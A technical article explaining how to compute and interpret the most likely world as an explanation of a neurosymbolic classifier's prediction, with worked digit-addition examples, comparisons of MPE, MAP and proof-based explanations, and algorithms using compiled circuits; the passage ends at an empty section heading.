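# Explaining a neurosymbolic classifier's predictions by their most likely worlds

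## What a most likely world is

A neurosymbolic classifier combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network estimates the values of a few named variables from raw data, such as an image, and the rules compute the answer from those values. For road scenes, for example, the network might estimate whether the traffic light is red and whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, and the rule might be to stop if either is true. Because the variables have names that people understand, a user can ask for a complete list of values from which the rules yield the answer. Usually many such lists exist. The most likely world is the list with the highest probability under the network's estimates, and it can serve as an explanation of the answer.

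*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) compares more than two dozen neurosymbolic systems and proposes a common definition, in which a logic function selects the assignments of values that matter, a belief function gives each assignment a weight, and the system adds up the products of the two functions. A most likely world makes sense when the rules are either true or false and the weights are probabilities. Some systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Several of these, such as Logic Tensor Networks, evaluate only one assignment of partial truth values, so there is no set of worlds to choose from.

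### The parts of the classifier

The usual teaching example is the addition of two handwritten digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum. An image of a 3 and an image of a 5 come with the label 8, but neither image is labelled with its own digit. The programmer supplies the rule of addition in a single line of code. Training adjusts the neural network until the correct sums become probable, and the network learns to recognise digits in the process. An ordinary neural network that sorts pairs of images into the 19 possible sums has to learn addition as well. DeepProbLog's digit recogniser can also be used to add longer numbers without further training. Researchers still use the task, and *DeepProofLog* (2025) applies it to sums of long numbers.

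van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NESI*, gave a compact notation for the parts of such a system. The input x is the pair of images, say a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 8. A symbol is a named discrete variable whose value the neural network estimates (many papers say "concept"). Here the symbols are "first digit" and "second digit", and each has ten possible values. A world w assigns a value to every symbol, so (5, 8) is a world and so is (4, 9). The perception network is the neural network that maps the input to a belief P, which consists of the probabilities of each symbol's values. For two digits the belief is two lists of ten numbers.

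The last part is the symbolic function c, the known rules or program that compute the output y from a world. From (5, 8) it computes 13. The function can be any deterministic computation. In another task, the perception network estimates how difficult each tile of a game map is to cross, and the symbolic function is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route with the lowest total difficulty. The output is a path, which is a structured output, meaning it has several related parts. In A-NeSI, the sum 13 is also structured, because the system predicts its digits 1 and 3 separately.

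The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its values:

p(w | P) = P₁(w₁) × P₂(w₂) × … × Pₖ(wₖ)

Here k is the number of symbols, and Pᵢ(wᵢ) is the probability, under the belief, that symbol i has the value wᵢ. The product relies on the independence assumption that the symbols' values are statistically independent given the input. This assumption is fairly natural for two separate images of digits, and it keeps the belief small, since 20 numbers describe all 100 worlds. Some other systems, such as Semantic Probabilistic Layers in De Smet and De Raedt's comparison, go beyond a plain product. Semantic Probabilistic Layers represent the belief as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products.

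A world is consistent with an output y if the symbolic function computes y from it, that is, if c(w) = y. The probability of an output is the total probability of its consistent worlds:

p(y | P) = Σ p(w | P), over all worlds w with c(w) = y

Computer scientists call this calculation weighted model counting. In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula true, and the calculation adds up the probabilities of all such assignments.

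The most likely world is the consistent world with the highest probability:

w* = argmax p(w | y, P), over all worlds w

"Argmax" means the w that maximizes the expression. By the definition of conditional probability, p(w | y, P) equals p(w | P) divided by p(y | P) if w is consistent with y, and zero otherwise. The divisor is the same for every consistent world, so it does not affect which one is most likely. Kwisthout (2011) makes the same observation about the general problem in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*. Finding w* therefore only requires comparing the products p(w | P) of the consistent worlds, not computing the total p(y | P). The quotient is the world's posterior share, which matters later as a test of how far a returned world can be relied on.

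Weighted model counting and the search for w* thus run over the same set of worlds, but weighted model counting sums their weights, while the search finds the largest. The search therefore does not quite fit the definition by De Smet and De Raedt, who note that returning the most likely interpretation takes an extra maximisation step.

### A worked example

Suppose each image can only show a 0, a 1 or a 2. The perception network gives digit A the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for these values, and digit B the probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. There are nine worlds. The world (0, 2), for instance, has probability 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

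| Sum | Consistent worlds and their probabilities | Probability of the sum | Most likely world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) 0.160 | 0.160 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) 0.100; (1, 0) 0.120 | 0.220 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2) 0.140; (1, 1) 0.075; (2, 0) 0.120 | 0.335 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) 0.105; (2, 1) 0.075 | 0.180 | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 2) 0.105 | 0.105 | (2, 2) |

The most likely sum is 2, with probability 0.335. If the classifier outputs 2, the most likely world for that output is (0, 2), so the explanation is "the first digit is 0 and the second digit is 2". The posterior probability of this world is 0.14 / 0.335, or about 0.42, so the other two worlds account for more than half of the probability that the sum is 2.

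The explanation assigns digit B the value 2, although the perception network gives 0 a higher probability for that image (0.4) than 2 (0.35). This is correct because the two digits, which are independent under the belief, become dependent once the sum is fixed. If the sum is 2 and digit A is 0, digit B has to be 2. Choosing the most likely value of each digit separately gives (0, 0), which does not add up to 2.

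The symbols' values have to be chosen together. Picking the most likely value of each symbol separately, even after taking the output into account, works in the example above but can fail badly. *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (Pearl, 1987) gives an example from circuit repair, in which a chain of gates has an output that is on only if all three inputs are on. A technician finds the output off and the second input on, so the first input, the third or both must be off. Before the observation, the first input had a 0.45 chance of being off and the third a 0.40 chance. Afterwards, these chances rise to about 0.67 and 0.60, so picking the more likely state of each input gives "both are off". Yet that is the least likely of the three explanations, with a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.40 for only the first input being off and 0.33 for only the third.

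A consistent world can also be false. If the two images in the worked example both show a 1, the classifier correctly answers 2, but its most likely world (0, 2) gets both digits wrong. van Krieken and colleagues also distinguish possible worlds from correct ones: (4, 9) adds up to 13, but it does not describe an image of a 5 next to an image of an 8. The definition of w* refers only to the belief and the rules, so it cannot establish whether the belief matches the image.

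### The most likely output and the output of the most likely world

Of the nine worlds in the example, (0, 0) has the highest probability, 0.16, and the symbolic function computes 0 from it. The most likely sum, however, is 2. Three less probable worlds give this sum, and their combined probability is more than twice that of (0, 0).

A neurosymbolic classifier can therefore choose the output with the highest total probability, argmax p(y | P), or apply the rules to the most probable world, c(argmax p(w | P)). If the belief is accurate, the first method is the most likely to get the sum right, and the second is the most likely to get every digit right. Both aims are reasonable, and in the example they lead to different answers.

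A-NeSI supports both approaches. Its "symbolic prediction" applies the rules to the most likely world. Its "neural prediction" uses the prediction model, a second neural network that only approximates the probability of each output given the belief. The version of A-NeSI that also produces explanations reached 97.37% accuracy on single-digit sums with either method. On sums of two fifteen-digit numbers, it reached 76.84% with symbolic prediction and 61.77% with neural prediction. Van Krieken and colleagues take the lower accuracy of neural prediction as a sign that the prediction model had not fully learned the task. We therefore can't tell from these figures how accurate the exact most likely output would have been, since nobody could compute it by enumeration at that length.

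The choice also determines how much work an explanation takes. If the classifier used symbolic prediction, the most likely world is the one from which it computed the output, because that world is consistent with the output and no other world is more probable. Under the independence assumption, one can read it off symbol by symbol. If the classifier chose the output by its total probability, finding the most likely world requires a search among the worlds consistent with that output. One therefore needs to know how the classifier made a prediction before explaining it. In the example, a system that outputs 2 and shows the user (0, 0), the most probable world overall, has explained a different output.

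The two methods always agree when a single world has a probability above one half, because that world's output then has a probability above one half too, and no other output can be more likely. If a perception network gives 0.99 to one value for each of two digits, the most likely world has a probability of 0.98. With thirty digits, as when adding two fifteen-digit numbers, the same confidence per digit gives the most likely world a probability of 0.74, and a confidence of 0.97 gives it only 0.40. In that last case the methods can disagree, but only if enough of the remaining probability belongs to worlds that share one other sum.

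### How fast consistent worlds multiply

Six pairs of digits add up to 13: (4, 9), (5, 8), (6, 7) and the same pairs in reverse. For two-digit numbers, 64 pairs add up to 135, since the first number can be anything from 36 to 99. Each further digit multiplies the number of options by about ten. Van Krieken and colleagues estimate around 10¹⁵ options per query for fifteen-digit numbers.

Listing 10¹⁵ worlds for every prediction is infeasible, and no known method finds the most likely world efficiently for all rules. The problem is NP-hard in general, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Kwisthout adds that finding an explanation that is only "good enough" is also NP-hard, under any reasonable definition of "good enough".

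The number of worlds alone can overstate the difficulty, though, because the difficulty depends more on how far the rules can be broken into smaller steps. Addition proceeds column by column, and only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. *DeepProofLog* uses this structure in its program, which adds two digits and the incoming carry, keeps the last digit of the result and passes on the new carry. A calculation organised this way can track the probability of each carry instead of listing the pairs of numbers.

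The other effect is on the explanation. If the perception network gives all digit values equal probability, each of the six worlds behind 13 has a posterior share of one sixth, and each of the 64 worlds behind 135 has a share of one sixty-fourth. The worlds behind each sum then tie for most likely, so any choice among them is arbitrary. A confident network can still concentrate nearly all of the probability on one world, however many others are consistent. The number of consistent worlds is therefore little help in understanding a particular prediction without the belief.

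### Where the task comes from

Reasoning from an observation back to what would account for it is called abduction, a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, abduction in its modern sense is also known as inference to the best explanation, and philosophers still dispute its exact form and whether it is justified. The word "best" was added later, as Peirce's writings on abduction never refer to a best explanation (Douven, 2025, *Supplement to Abduction*).

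In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the "likeliest" explanation, which is the most probable, from the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton favoured the loveliest. He argued that an account of science on which researchers infer the most probable hypothesis tells us little, because we want to know how they judge what is probable. His distinction also applies to a neurosymbolic classifier, although his objection does not, because the perception network supplies the probabilities. A most likely world is by construction the likeliest explanation, but it may not help anyone understand the output.

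In 1987, Pearl made finding the most likely explanation a precise computational task. He observed that physicians tend to state a diagnosis as a package, such as two disorders that together caused an organ to deteriorate, without attaching a number to each part. He defined the "most probable explanation" of some evidence as the assignment of values to all variables that has the highest probability given that evidence. This is the definition of w* above, with the evidence in place of the output. Pearl thought committing to this explanation was justified when it was much more probable than the second best, or when someone had to make a final choice and all mistakes were equally bad. Otherwise, he wanted it reported with its probability and the second-best explanation. By that standard, the world (0, 2) in the worked example should not appear alone, because its probability of 0.14 is only slightly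 higher than the 0.12 of the second-best world, (2, 0).

Researchers have since given this task many names, including belief revision, maximum probability assignment and scenario-based explanation. Kwisthout reports a rough consensus on "most probable explanation", or MPE, for the version that assigns a value to every variable outside the evidence. "Partial MAP" (for maximum a posteriori) assigns values to only some of them and sums over the rest.

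In a logic program, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer derives what follows. Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, attached probabilities to the hypotheses of such a program and showed that the result could represent any discrete Bayesian network. This connected the logical notion of abduction to Pearl's probabilistic one. Later languages also combined logic programs with probabilities. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) defines the task for one of them, ProbLog, as finding the most likely joint state of everything unobserved given the evidence.

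*MAP Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Bellodi, Alberti and colleagues, 2020) phrases it in terms of worlds and gives a small example. A person picks a ball with probability 0.6, and a picked ball is red, green or blue with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The evidence is that the person did not pick a blue ball. This holds in five of the six worlds, whose probabilities sum to 0.94. The most probable of the five is the one in which the person picks a red ball, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The steps are the same as in the table of sums, except that a programmer wrote the probabilities by hand.

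DeepProbLog removed that exception. Manhaeve and colleagues extended ProbLog so that a neural network could supply the probabilities, and left the meaning of the programs unchanged. They were interested in the probability of an output, which they needed for training. Van Krieken and colleagues then listed the most probable explanation among the quantities that a neurosymbolic system should be able to compute efficiently. To find it, they gave A-NeSI an explanation model, a neural network trained to return likely worlds given an output and a belief. They used this model only for adding digits, and not in their experiments on Sudoku grids and on paths across game maps. They left it to future work to study whether its explanations are helpful.

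## Choosing the symbols, the rules and the question

A most likely world depends on the symbols and rules, which a designer chooses before any computation starts, usually with accuracy in mind. These choices limit every later explanation. Whoever wants an explanation must then decide whether to ask for the values of all the symbols, the values of only some of them, or one way of deriving the output.

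### What the symbols and rules settle in advance

An explanation can contain only symbols that the designer supplied. In A-NeSI's path-planning task, each tile of the game map has one symbol, with five possible values for the cost of crossing the tile. A most likely world can therefore explain a detour by a high-cost tile, but not by water or forest, because no symbol stands for terrain. A user who wants explanations in terms of terrain needs a classifier with terrain symbols and a rule that converts terrain into cost.

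The form of the output also affects how specific a user's question can be. In another A-NeSI task, the system judges whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku. Van Krieken and colleagues had the symbolic function compute, for each pair of cells in the same row, column or block, whether their digits differ, although a single yes or no would have been enough. They chose this output because it is easier to learn, but it also lets the user ask a more specific question. Nearly every possible grid is consistent with "invalid", whereas only nine pairs of digits are consistent with "these two cells match".

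Kwisthout points out in *Most Inforbable Explanations* that research on most probable explanations usually leaves such choices to the modeller, although in practice they are part of the reasoning. Clinicians, for example, decide during an examination which findings are relevant and how specific the diagnosis should be. A general practitioner needs enough detail to prescribe a drug, while the patient's project manager only needs to know why the patient is away from work. A designer who fixes the symbols in advance has to guess which of these people will ask. Giving the symbols good names also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned to detect what the names describe, so this has to be tested separately.

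Because the symbolic function is deterministic, every consistent world yields the output with certainty, so p(y | w) = 1. For example, the worlds (5, 8) and (4, 9) both always produce the sum 13. Only the belief can therefore rank consistent worlds. In a medical model, by contrast, one disease might cause a symptom in 90% of patients and another in 20%, so the diseases also differ in how well they account for the symptom.

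### Three questions about one output

Suppose a road-scene classifier outputs "stop" if the light is red (A) or a pedestrian is on the crossing (B). The perception network assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.6 to B.

| World | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| red light, pedestrian | 0.54 | stop |
| red light, no pedestrian | 0.36 | stop |
| no red light, pedestrian | 0.06 | stop |
| neither | 0.04 | go |

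The probability of "stop" is 0.96. The most likely world, or MPE, contains both the red light and the pedestrian. Its posterior probability is 0.54 / 0.96, or about 0.56.

A user who cares about only some of the symbols can ask the partial MAP question, or MAP for short. Its answer is the assignment s to the chosen symbols that maximizes

Σ p(w | y, P), over all worlds w that contain s

For the light alone, the answer is "red", with a posterior probability of 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94.

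A user can also ask for the most probable proof, which researchers often call the Viterbi proof. A proof is one derivation of the output from the rules, using only the values it needs. It resembles a minimal sufficient reason, the subject of a later section. "Stop" has two proofs here, one from the red light and one from the pedestrian. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of the values it uses, so the red light proof is more probable, at 0.9 against 0.6. It leaves out the pedestrian. Proofs can overlap, since a world with both a red light and a pedestrian belongs to both proofs here, so their probabilities can add up to more than the probability of the output.

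For the addition of two digits, the most probable proof and the most likely world are the same, because every derivation of a sum uses both digits. They differ when the rules allow alternatives, or when some symbols do not matter in some cases.

Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2021) ask all three questions about a small program in *Abduction with Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics*. The program models eruptions on the volcanic island of Stromboli. A sudden release of energy has probability 0.7. A rupture along the southwest–northeast fault has probability 0.5, and one along the east–west fault 0.4. If energy is released, each ruptured fault triggers an eruption with probability 0.6, with a separate random choice for each fault. The evidence is that an eruption occurred.

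| Question | Answer | Joint probability with the eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely complete world | Energy release; southwest–northeast rupture only; both faults set to trigger an eruption if they rupture | 0.0756 |
| Most likely values of the two ruptures | Southwest–northeast rupture only | 0.126 |
| Most probable proof | Energy release; southwest–northeast rupture; that fault triggers the eruption | 0.21 |

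The answers agree about the southwest–northeast fault, but the complete world also specifies what the east–west fault would have done if it had ruptured. This detail does not affect the eruption. The probabilities differ mainly because the world specifies more than the proof, so the proof's probability of 0.21 does not make it a more reliable answer than the world.

Azzolini and colleagues study a fourth task, in which some facts have no probabilities and the system looks for the smallest set of them that makes the observation most probable. If the two ruptures are such facts, the system assumes both, because the eruption then has a probability of 0.588, compared with 0.42 if it assumes only one. The task suits facts that someone can choose, such as the streets on a route to work. A neurosymbolic classifier assigns a probability to every symbol, so there is no need to treat the symbols this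 way.

### When the answers conflict

MPE and MAP can give opposite values for the same symbol. Suppose symbol A is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, and symbol B is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The output holds in the worlds (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), which have probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. The most likely world is (0, 1), so MPE gives A the value 0. The two worlds with A = 1 together have probability 0.30, which is 60% of the output's total of 0.50, so MAP for A alone gives the value 1. Both answers are correct, but MAP is the one to use for the value of A, and MPE for one complete scenario.

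The answers to two MAP questions can also conflict. In an example by Bellodi and colleagues, a patient tests positive for a disease. The disease and an equipment malfunction each have a prior probability of 0.05. A malfunction always gives a positive result, and the disease gives one with probability 0.999. If the question concerns only the disease, the answer is that the patient is ill, but if it concerns both the disease and the malfunction, the answer is that the equipment failed and the patient is well.

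The margins are very small. The joint probability with the positive result is 0.0475 for malfunction without disease, 0.04745 for disease without malfunction, and 0.0025 for the remaining case, in which both are present. When the question concerns the disease alone, this last case counts towards "ill" and makes it the more likely answer. A bare answer of "ill" or "well" would hide how close the probabilities are and how the answer depends on which other symbols were part of the question.

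### Irrelevant symbols and finer values

Suppose the designer of the road-scene classifier adds a symbol that the rules never use, such as whether a parked car faces left or right, and the perception network gives each value a probability of 0.5. The probabilities for the light and the pedestrian do not change, but every complete world splits into two, each half as probable as the original. The highest probability of any world falls from 0.54 to 0.27, and two worlds tie for first place. With ten such symbols, 1,024 worlds tie, each with a probability of about 0.0005.

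Under the independence assumption, an irrelevant symbol reduces the probabilities of all worlds in the same proportion, so it cannot change which light and pedestrian values appear in the most likely world. But it makes the posterior share useless for judging how far to rely on those values. Summing over the irrelevant symbols fixes this by turning the question into MAP for the remaining symbols, which restores the share of 0.54.

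Extra detail does more harm when it divides some alternatives and not others. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) discusses an example of Pearl's in which a patient with a certain symptom has a 0.8 probability of being perfectly healthy and a 0.2 probability of having a fatal disease. If the model also includes which of eight equally likely holidays the patient will take next year if healthy, each healthy world has a probability of only 0.1, and the fatal disease becomes the most probable explanation.

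A neurosymbolic classifier can have the same problem if a designer divides the values of a symbol too finely. In the example with A and B above, the rules treat B = 2 and B = 3 alike. If the designer merges them into one value with probability 0.6, the most likely world becomes A = 1 with the merged value, with probability 0.30, and the conflict with MAP disappears. Merging values that the rules never distinguish therefore makes sense, unless users need to see the difference.

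Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, adds that a world does not show the chain of inferences behind the output, even when everything in it is relevant. Vidal instead displays the derivation as a tree, labelled with the choices it depends on. In one example, the conclusion that a person has covid can follow from a positive test, with probability 0.9, or from contact with an infected person, with probability 0.36. A tree shows these as separate routes, whereas a world would list the choices without connecting them. Vidal left the software and its practical evaluation to future work.

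### Whether the most probable answer explains anything

A more basic objection is that a probable hypothesis may do nothing to account for the evidence, and trimming irrelevant details does not answer it. Chajewska and Halpern imagine a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times out of ten, and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The most probable explanation is that the coin was one of the 99, yet the toss has lowered the probability of this hypothesis from 0.99 to about 0.92. Chajewska and Halpern accept that it may be the right diagnosis, but they doubt that it deserves to be called an explanation.

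They measure explanatory power by how many times more probable the evidence becomes if the hypothesis is true. For the tails-biased coin the ratio is 0.9 / 0.108, or about 8.3, and for a heads-biased coin it is about 0.93. Explanatory power alone would favour far-fetched hypotheses, so they also consider prior probability, and prefer one hypothesis to another only if it is at least as good on both. The two kinds of coin are then incomparable, and the user has to decide whether explanatory power or prior probability matters more.

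Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, combine the two considerations in a single score. Their explanatory gain is the logarithm of the same ratio, and their explanatory power adds a share of the explanation's own probability:

power = log₂(P(y | e) / P(y)) + γ × P(e)

Here e is the explanation and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. They also prove that every explanation that guarantees the output has the same gain, the highest possible. In the earlier example of digits between 0 and 2, the three worlds that give the sum 2 each have a gain of log₂(1 / 0.335), or about 1.58. The objection about the coins therefore does not apply when the candidates are complete worlds under deterministic rules, because they all account for the output equally well.

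It matters again once shorter explanations are allowed. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, 2014) proposes choosing the partial assignment with the highest generalised Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the assignment holds, divided by its probability if the assignment does not hold. In the road scene, the factor is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, for the red light alone, 1.11 for the pedestrian alone and 1.10 for both together. The method returns the red light, as the most probable proof does. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives a similar medical case, in which the most relevant explanation of a patient's shortness of breath omits smoking, although the most probable explanation includes it.

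Kwisthout keeps probability as the measure but allows the answer to be a set of worlds. The set should have a high total probability, contain few worlds and have a short description. In one of his cases, a patient has only chronic bronchitis with probability 0.48, only emphysema with probability 0.37 and both with probability 0.10. These worlds share the description "COPD, and no other lung disease", with a total probability of 0.95. Using just the most likely world would commit the doctor to a diagnosis of bronchitis alone, which has a probability below one half. When one world has a probability of 0.87, Kwisthout returns just that world. His approach requires someone to decide how much detail to give up for a given gain in probability.

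There is some evidence about which criterion matches people's judgments. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) gave participants short stories with stated probabilities, asked them to write down the single best explanation of an event, and analysed 109 answers. In stories about a genetic risk and a vaccine, or an equivalent set of causes, the rank correlation between people's answers and each criterion's ranking was 0.83 for the most relevant explanation and 0.32 for MPE.

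Their other stories are closer to a neurosymbolic classifier, because the causes fully determine the outcome. In one, an alien has a fever if it has disease A, or disease B together with C or D. Here the correlation was −0.06 for MPE and only 0.20 for the most relevant explanation. Across these stories, 40% of participants named A, while 43% named B and C, which is both less probable and more complicated. In a second experiment, 165 people rated ready-made explanations, and MPE again did slightly worse than the most relevant explanation (5.26 against 5.43 out of 7 for the deterministic stories). These results are a good reason not to assume that people will find the most probable world the best explanation, but they give much weaker support to any particular replacement when the rules are deterministic.

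### The case for the most likely world

The main argument for MPE is that it needs no criterion besides probability. Complete worlds all have the same explanatory power, and Chajewska and Halpern note that their ordering then ranks them by probability, as Pearl's does. Probability alone doesn't work for partial explanations, because leaving something out never makes an explanation less probable. "The light is red" is at least as probable as "the light is red and there is a pedestrian", and an empty explanation is certain. Every method for shorter explanations therefore needs another criterion, such as a Bayes factor, a value for γ or a limit on the number of worlds.

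A complete world also lets the user recompute the output, which a MAP answer may not. In the example with A and B, MAP returns A = 1, but the rules do not give the output if B is also 1, so a user who sees only "A = 1" cannot tell whether the rules were satisfied. With the complete world (0, 1), the user can apply the rules and, if one of the values is wrong, look for the mistake.

The right explanation also depends on what the user wants explained. Chajewska and Halpern distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass explains why someone believes it rained, but not why it rained. Someone who asks why a classifier answered 13 is asking about the classifier's conclusion, so "It read the digits as 5 and 8" is a suitable reply even if another account would tell us more about the world. The reply is literally true if the classifier applied its rules to that world alone. If it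 added up the probabilities of many worlds instead, the most likely one is only the largest contribution to the answer.

These arguments support MPE for tasks such as addition, where every symbol matters and the user can check each value against the input. They are weaker for a scene with dozens of symbols, most of which have no effect on the output. A user who wants to know why the classifier did not give some other output needs a comparison between outputs, which MPE does not provide.

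### When the world is itself the output

So far, the world has been a hidden cause of the output, as when the digits explain the sum that the user sees. The same mathematics also covers constrained prediction, in which the user wants to predict the world itself. In an appendix, van Krieken and colleagues describe how A-NeSI could handle this task. The symbolic function returns 1 if a world satisfies a constraint and 0 otherwise. The prediction model estimates the probability that a world drawn at random from the belief satisfies the constraint. The explanation model returns likely worlds that satisfy the constraint, and these are the system's predictions.

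Suppose the system labels images with "red light" and "pedestrian", and the constraint is that every image in the collection has at least one of these labels. The belief and the calculation are the same as before, and the most likely world still contains both. But this world is now the answer itself, and the constraint explains only why the system attached at least one label. To learn why it attached "pedestrian", a user would have to examine the perception network.

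In path planning, a designer can make the tile costs the symbols and have the rules find the cheapest path. The costs in the most likely world are then the reasons for the path. If the symbols are instead the steps of the path, and the rules only check that the steps connect, the most likely world is the path itself, with no costs to justify it.

Training also differs because the training data for constrained prediction contain the correct worlds, unlike the data for digit addition. The perception network can therefore learn from these worlds directly, and a developer can compare the returned worlds with the labels. For images without labels, van Krieken and colleagues propose training the network to give more probability to worlds that satisfy the constraint. They expect this to be difficult when few worlds do so, because random samples would then almost always violate the constraint. They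 suggest drawing samples from the explanation model and removing any choice that cannot lead to a valid world.

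## Computing the most likely world by search, circuits and sampling

The simplest way to find a most likely world is to enumerate all the worlds, as in the earlier table of sums. This works for small tasks, such as one in *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) in which a perception network estimates the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, and a decision tree derives the plant species. The margin, shape and texture have six, five and four possible values, so there are only 120 worlds. Enumeration is impractical for a 9×9 Sudoku grid, which has 9⁸¹ worlds.

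A program can avoid checking most worlds by starting with the most probable one, working downwards and stopping at the first consistent one. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, point out that a program can efficiently list all worlds whose probability exceeds a threshold t, and that there are at most 1/t of them because the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1. In the earlier example with digits from 0 to 2, a search for the sum 2 rejects (0, 0), which has a probability of 0.16, and stops at (0, 2), which has a probability of 0.14. If the most likely consistent world has a probability of 0.01, the program checks at most 100 worlds. The method becomes slow when the user asks about an output that is very improbable under the belief.

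### Why no method is fast for all rules

Finding the most likely world is NP-hard because a method that always found it would also solve the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether arbitrary rules have any consistent world. An approximate answer is also hard to find, because even a poor explanation has to be consistent. *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2014) reports the same for general Bayesian networks, in which the variables can depend on one another.

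*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that weighted model counting is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which are at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Sometimes the most likely world is easy to find even though the total probability is hard to compute. When the rules are a list of alternative conditions, such as "a red light, or a pedestrian and a wet road", a program can take each condition, give the remaining symbols their most likely values, and pick the most likely of the resulting worlds. The total probability is harder to compute because the conditions overlap. Bellodi and colleagues cite a 1979 proof that computing it is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P. A user may therefore get the most likely world without its posterior share.

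These results concern the worst case, and many practical rules are easier.

### Compiled circuits

A compiler can translate the rules into a circuit of AND and OR nodes. In the road scene, "stop" means "A or B", where A is a red light with probability 0.9 and B is a pedestrian with probability 0.6. The compiler can turn this into a decision on A. If A is true, the output is "stop" whatever B is, and if A is false, the output is "stop" only if B is true. A program computes the probability of "stop" by multiplying at AND nodes and adding at OR nodes. It finds the most likely world by taking the larger value at OR nodes instead of the sum.

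| Calculation | A true | A false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Maxima, B left out | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Maxima, B filled in | 0.9 × max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.54 |

The branch in which A is true does not mention B. This does not affect sums, because the probabilities of B's two values add up to 1, but to compute a maximum the program has to multiply the branch's value by the larger of the two. Without this step it returns 0.9, which is the probability of the most probable proof, the red light alone. The incomplete calculation does not always return the probability of the most probable proof, however. If A had a probability of 0.3, it would return 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although the pedestrian alone is a proof with probability 0.6.

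A circuit is smooth if all branches of each OR node contain the same variables. A program can make any circuit smooth in polynomial time by adding redundant nodes. In a burglar-alarm example from *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*, the added node is "earthquake or no earthquake".

*Algebraic Model Counting* (Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt, 2012) proves which circuit properties each calculation needs. Sums and maxima both need smoothness in general, but only sums need branches that never overlap. If the road-scene circuit were a plain OR of A and B, summing would double-count the world where both are true and give 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, which can't be a probability. Maximizing would still give 0.54 after smoothing, because including a world twice doesn't change the maximum. The difference matters in practice because circuits with overlapping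 branches can be exponentially smaller.

To recover the world, the program records which branch had the larger value at each OR node and follows these choices down from the top. The work is proportional to the size of the circuit. A new image changes only the probabilities, so the same circuit can explain every input with that output, but an error in the circuit would affect all of these explanations. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) describes software that verifies that a compiled circuit is equivalent to the original formula. For calculations with maxima, a full verification would also have to check that the circuit is smooth.

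Partial MAP requires both summing and maximizing, and their order matters. In the earlier example of conflicting answers, the three consistent worlds (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) had probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Summing over B and then taking the maximum over A gives 0.30, which is correct for a question about A. Taking the maximum over A first and then summing over B gives 0.50. The circuit must therefore branch on the symbols in the question before all others.

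Bellodi and colleagues built both calculations into PITA, a system for probabilistic logic programs. PITA compiles a program into a binary decision diagram, in which each node tests one yes/no variable. For partial MAP, it reorders the diagram so that the variables in the question come first. They compared PITA with ProbLog 2.1 on four collections of artificial programs, with a limit of 24 hours per run. For complete worlds, ProbLog 2.1 uses a more compact type of circuit.

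For complete worlds, PITA was faster than ProbLog on programs with many-way choices, where ProbLog timed out from the thirteenth size onwards, and on programs about blood type inheritance, where ProbLog never finished. On programs with many negated conditions and on random graphs, the two were similar at small sizes, but PITA was slower at larger ones.

The results for partial MAP were also mixed. When the question covered 10% of the choices in a program with many-way choices, PITA took 1.8 seconds and ProbLog took 403. When it covered 20% of the choices in a blood-type program, PITA took almost an hour and ProbLog took under nine seconds. Only PITA produced answers for graphs with 100 or more nodes. Bellodi and colleagues recommend trying ProbLog first and PITA if ProbLog is too slow, which seems sensible because the times depend so much on the program.

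### Addition and Sudoku

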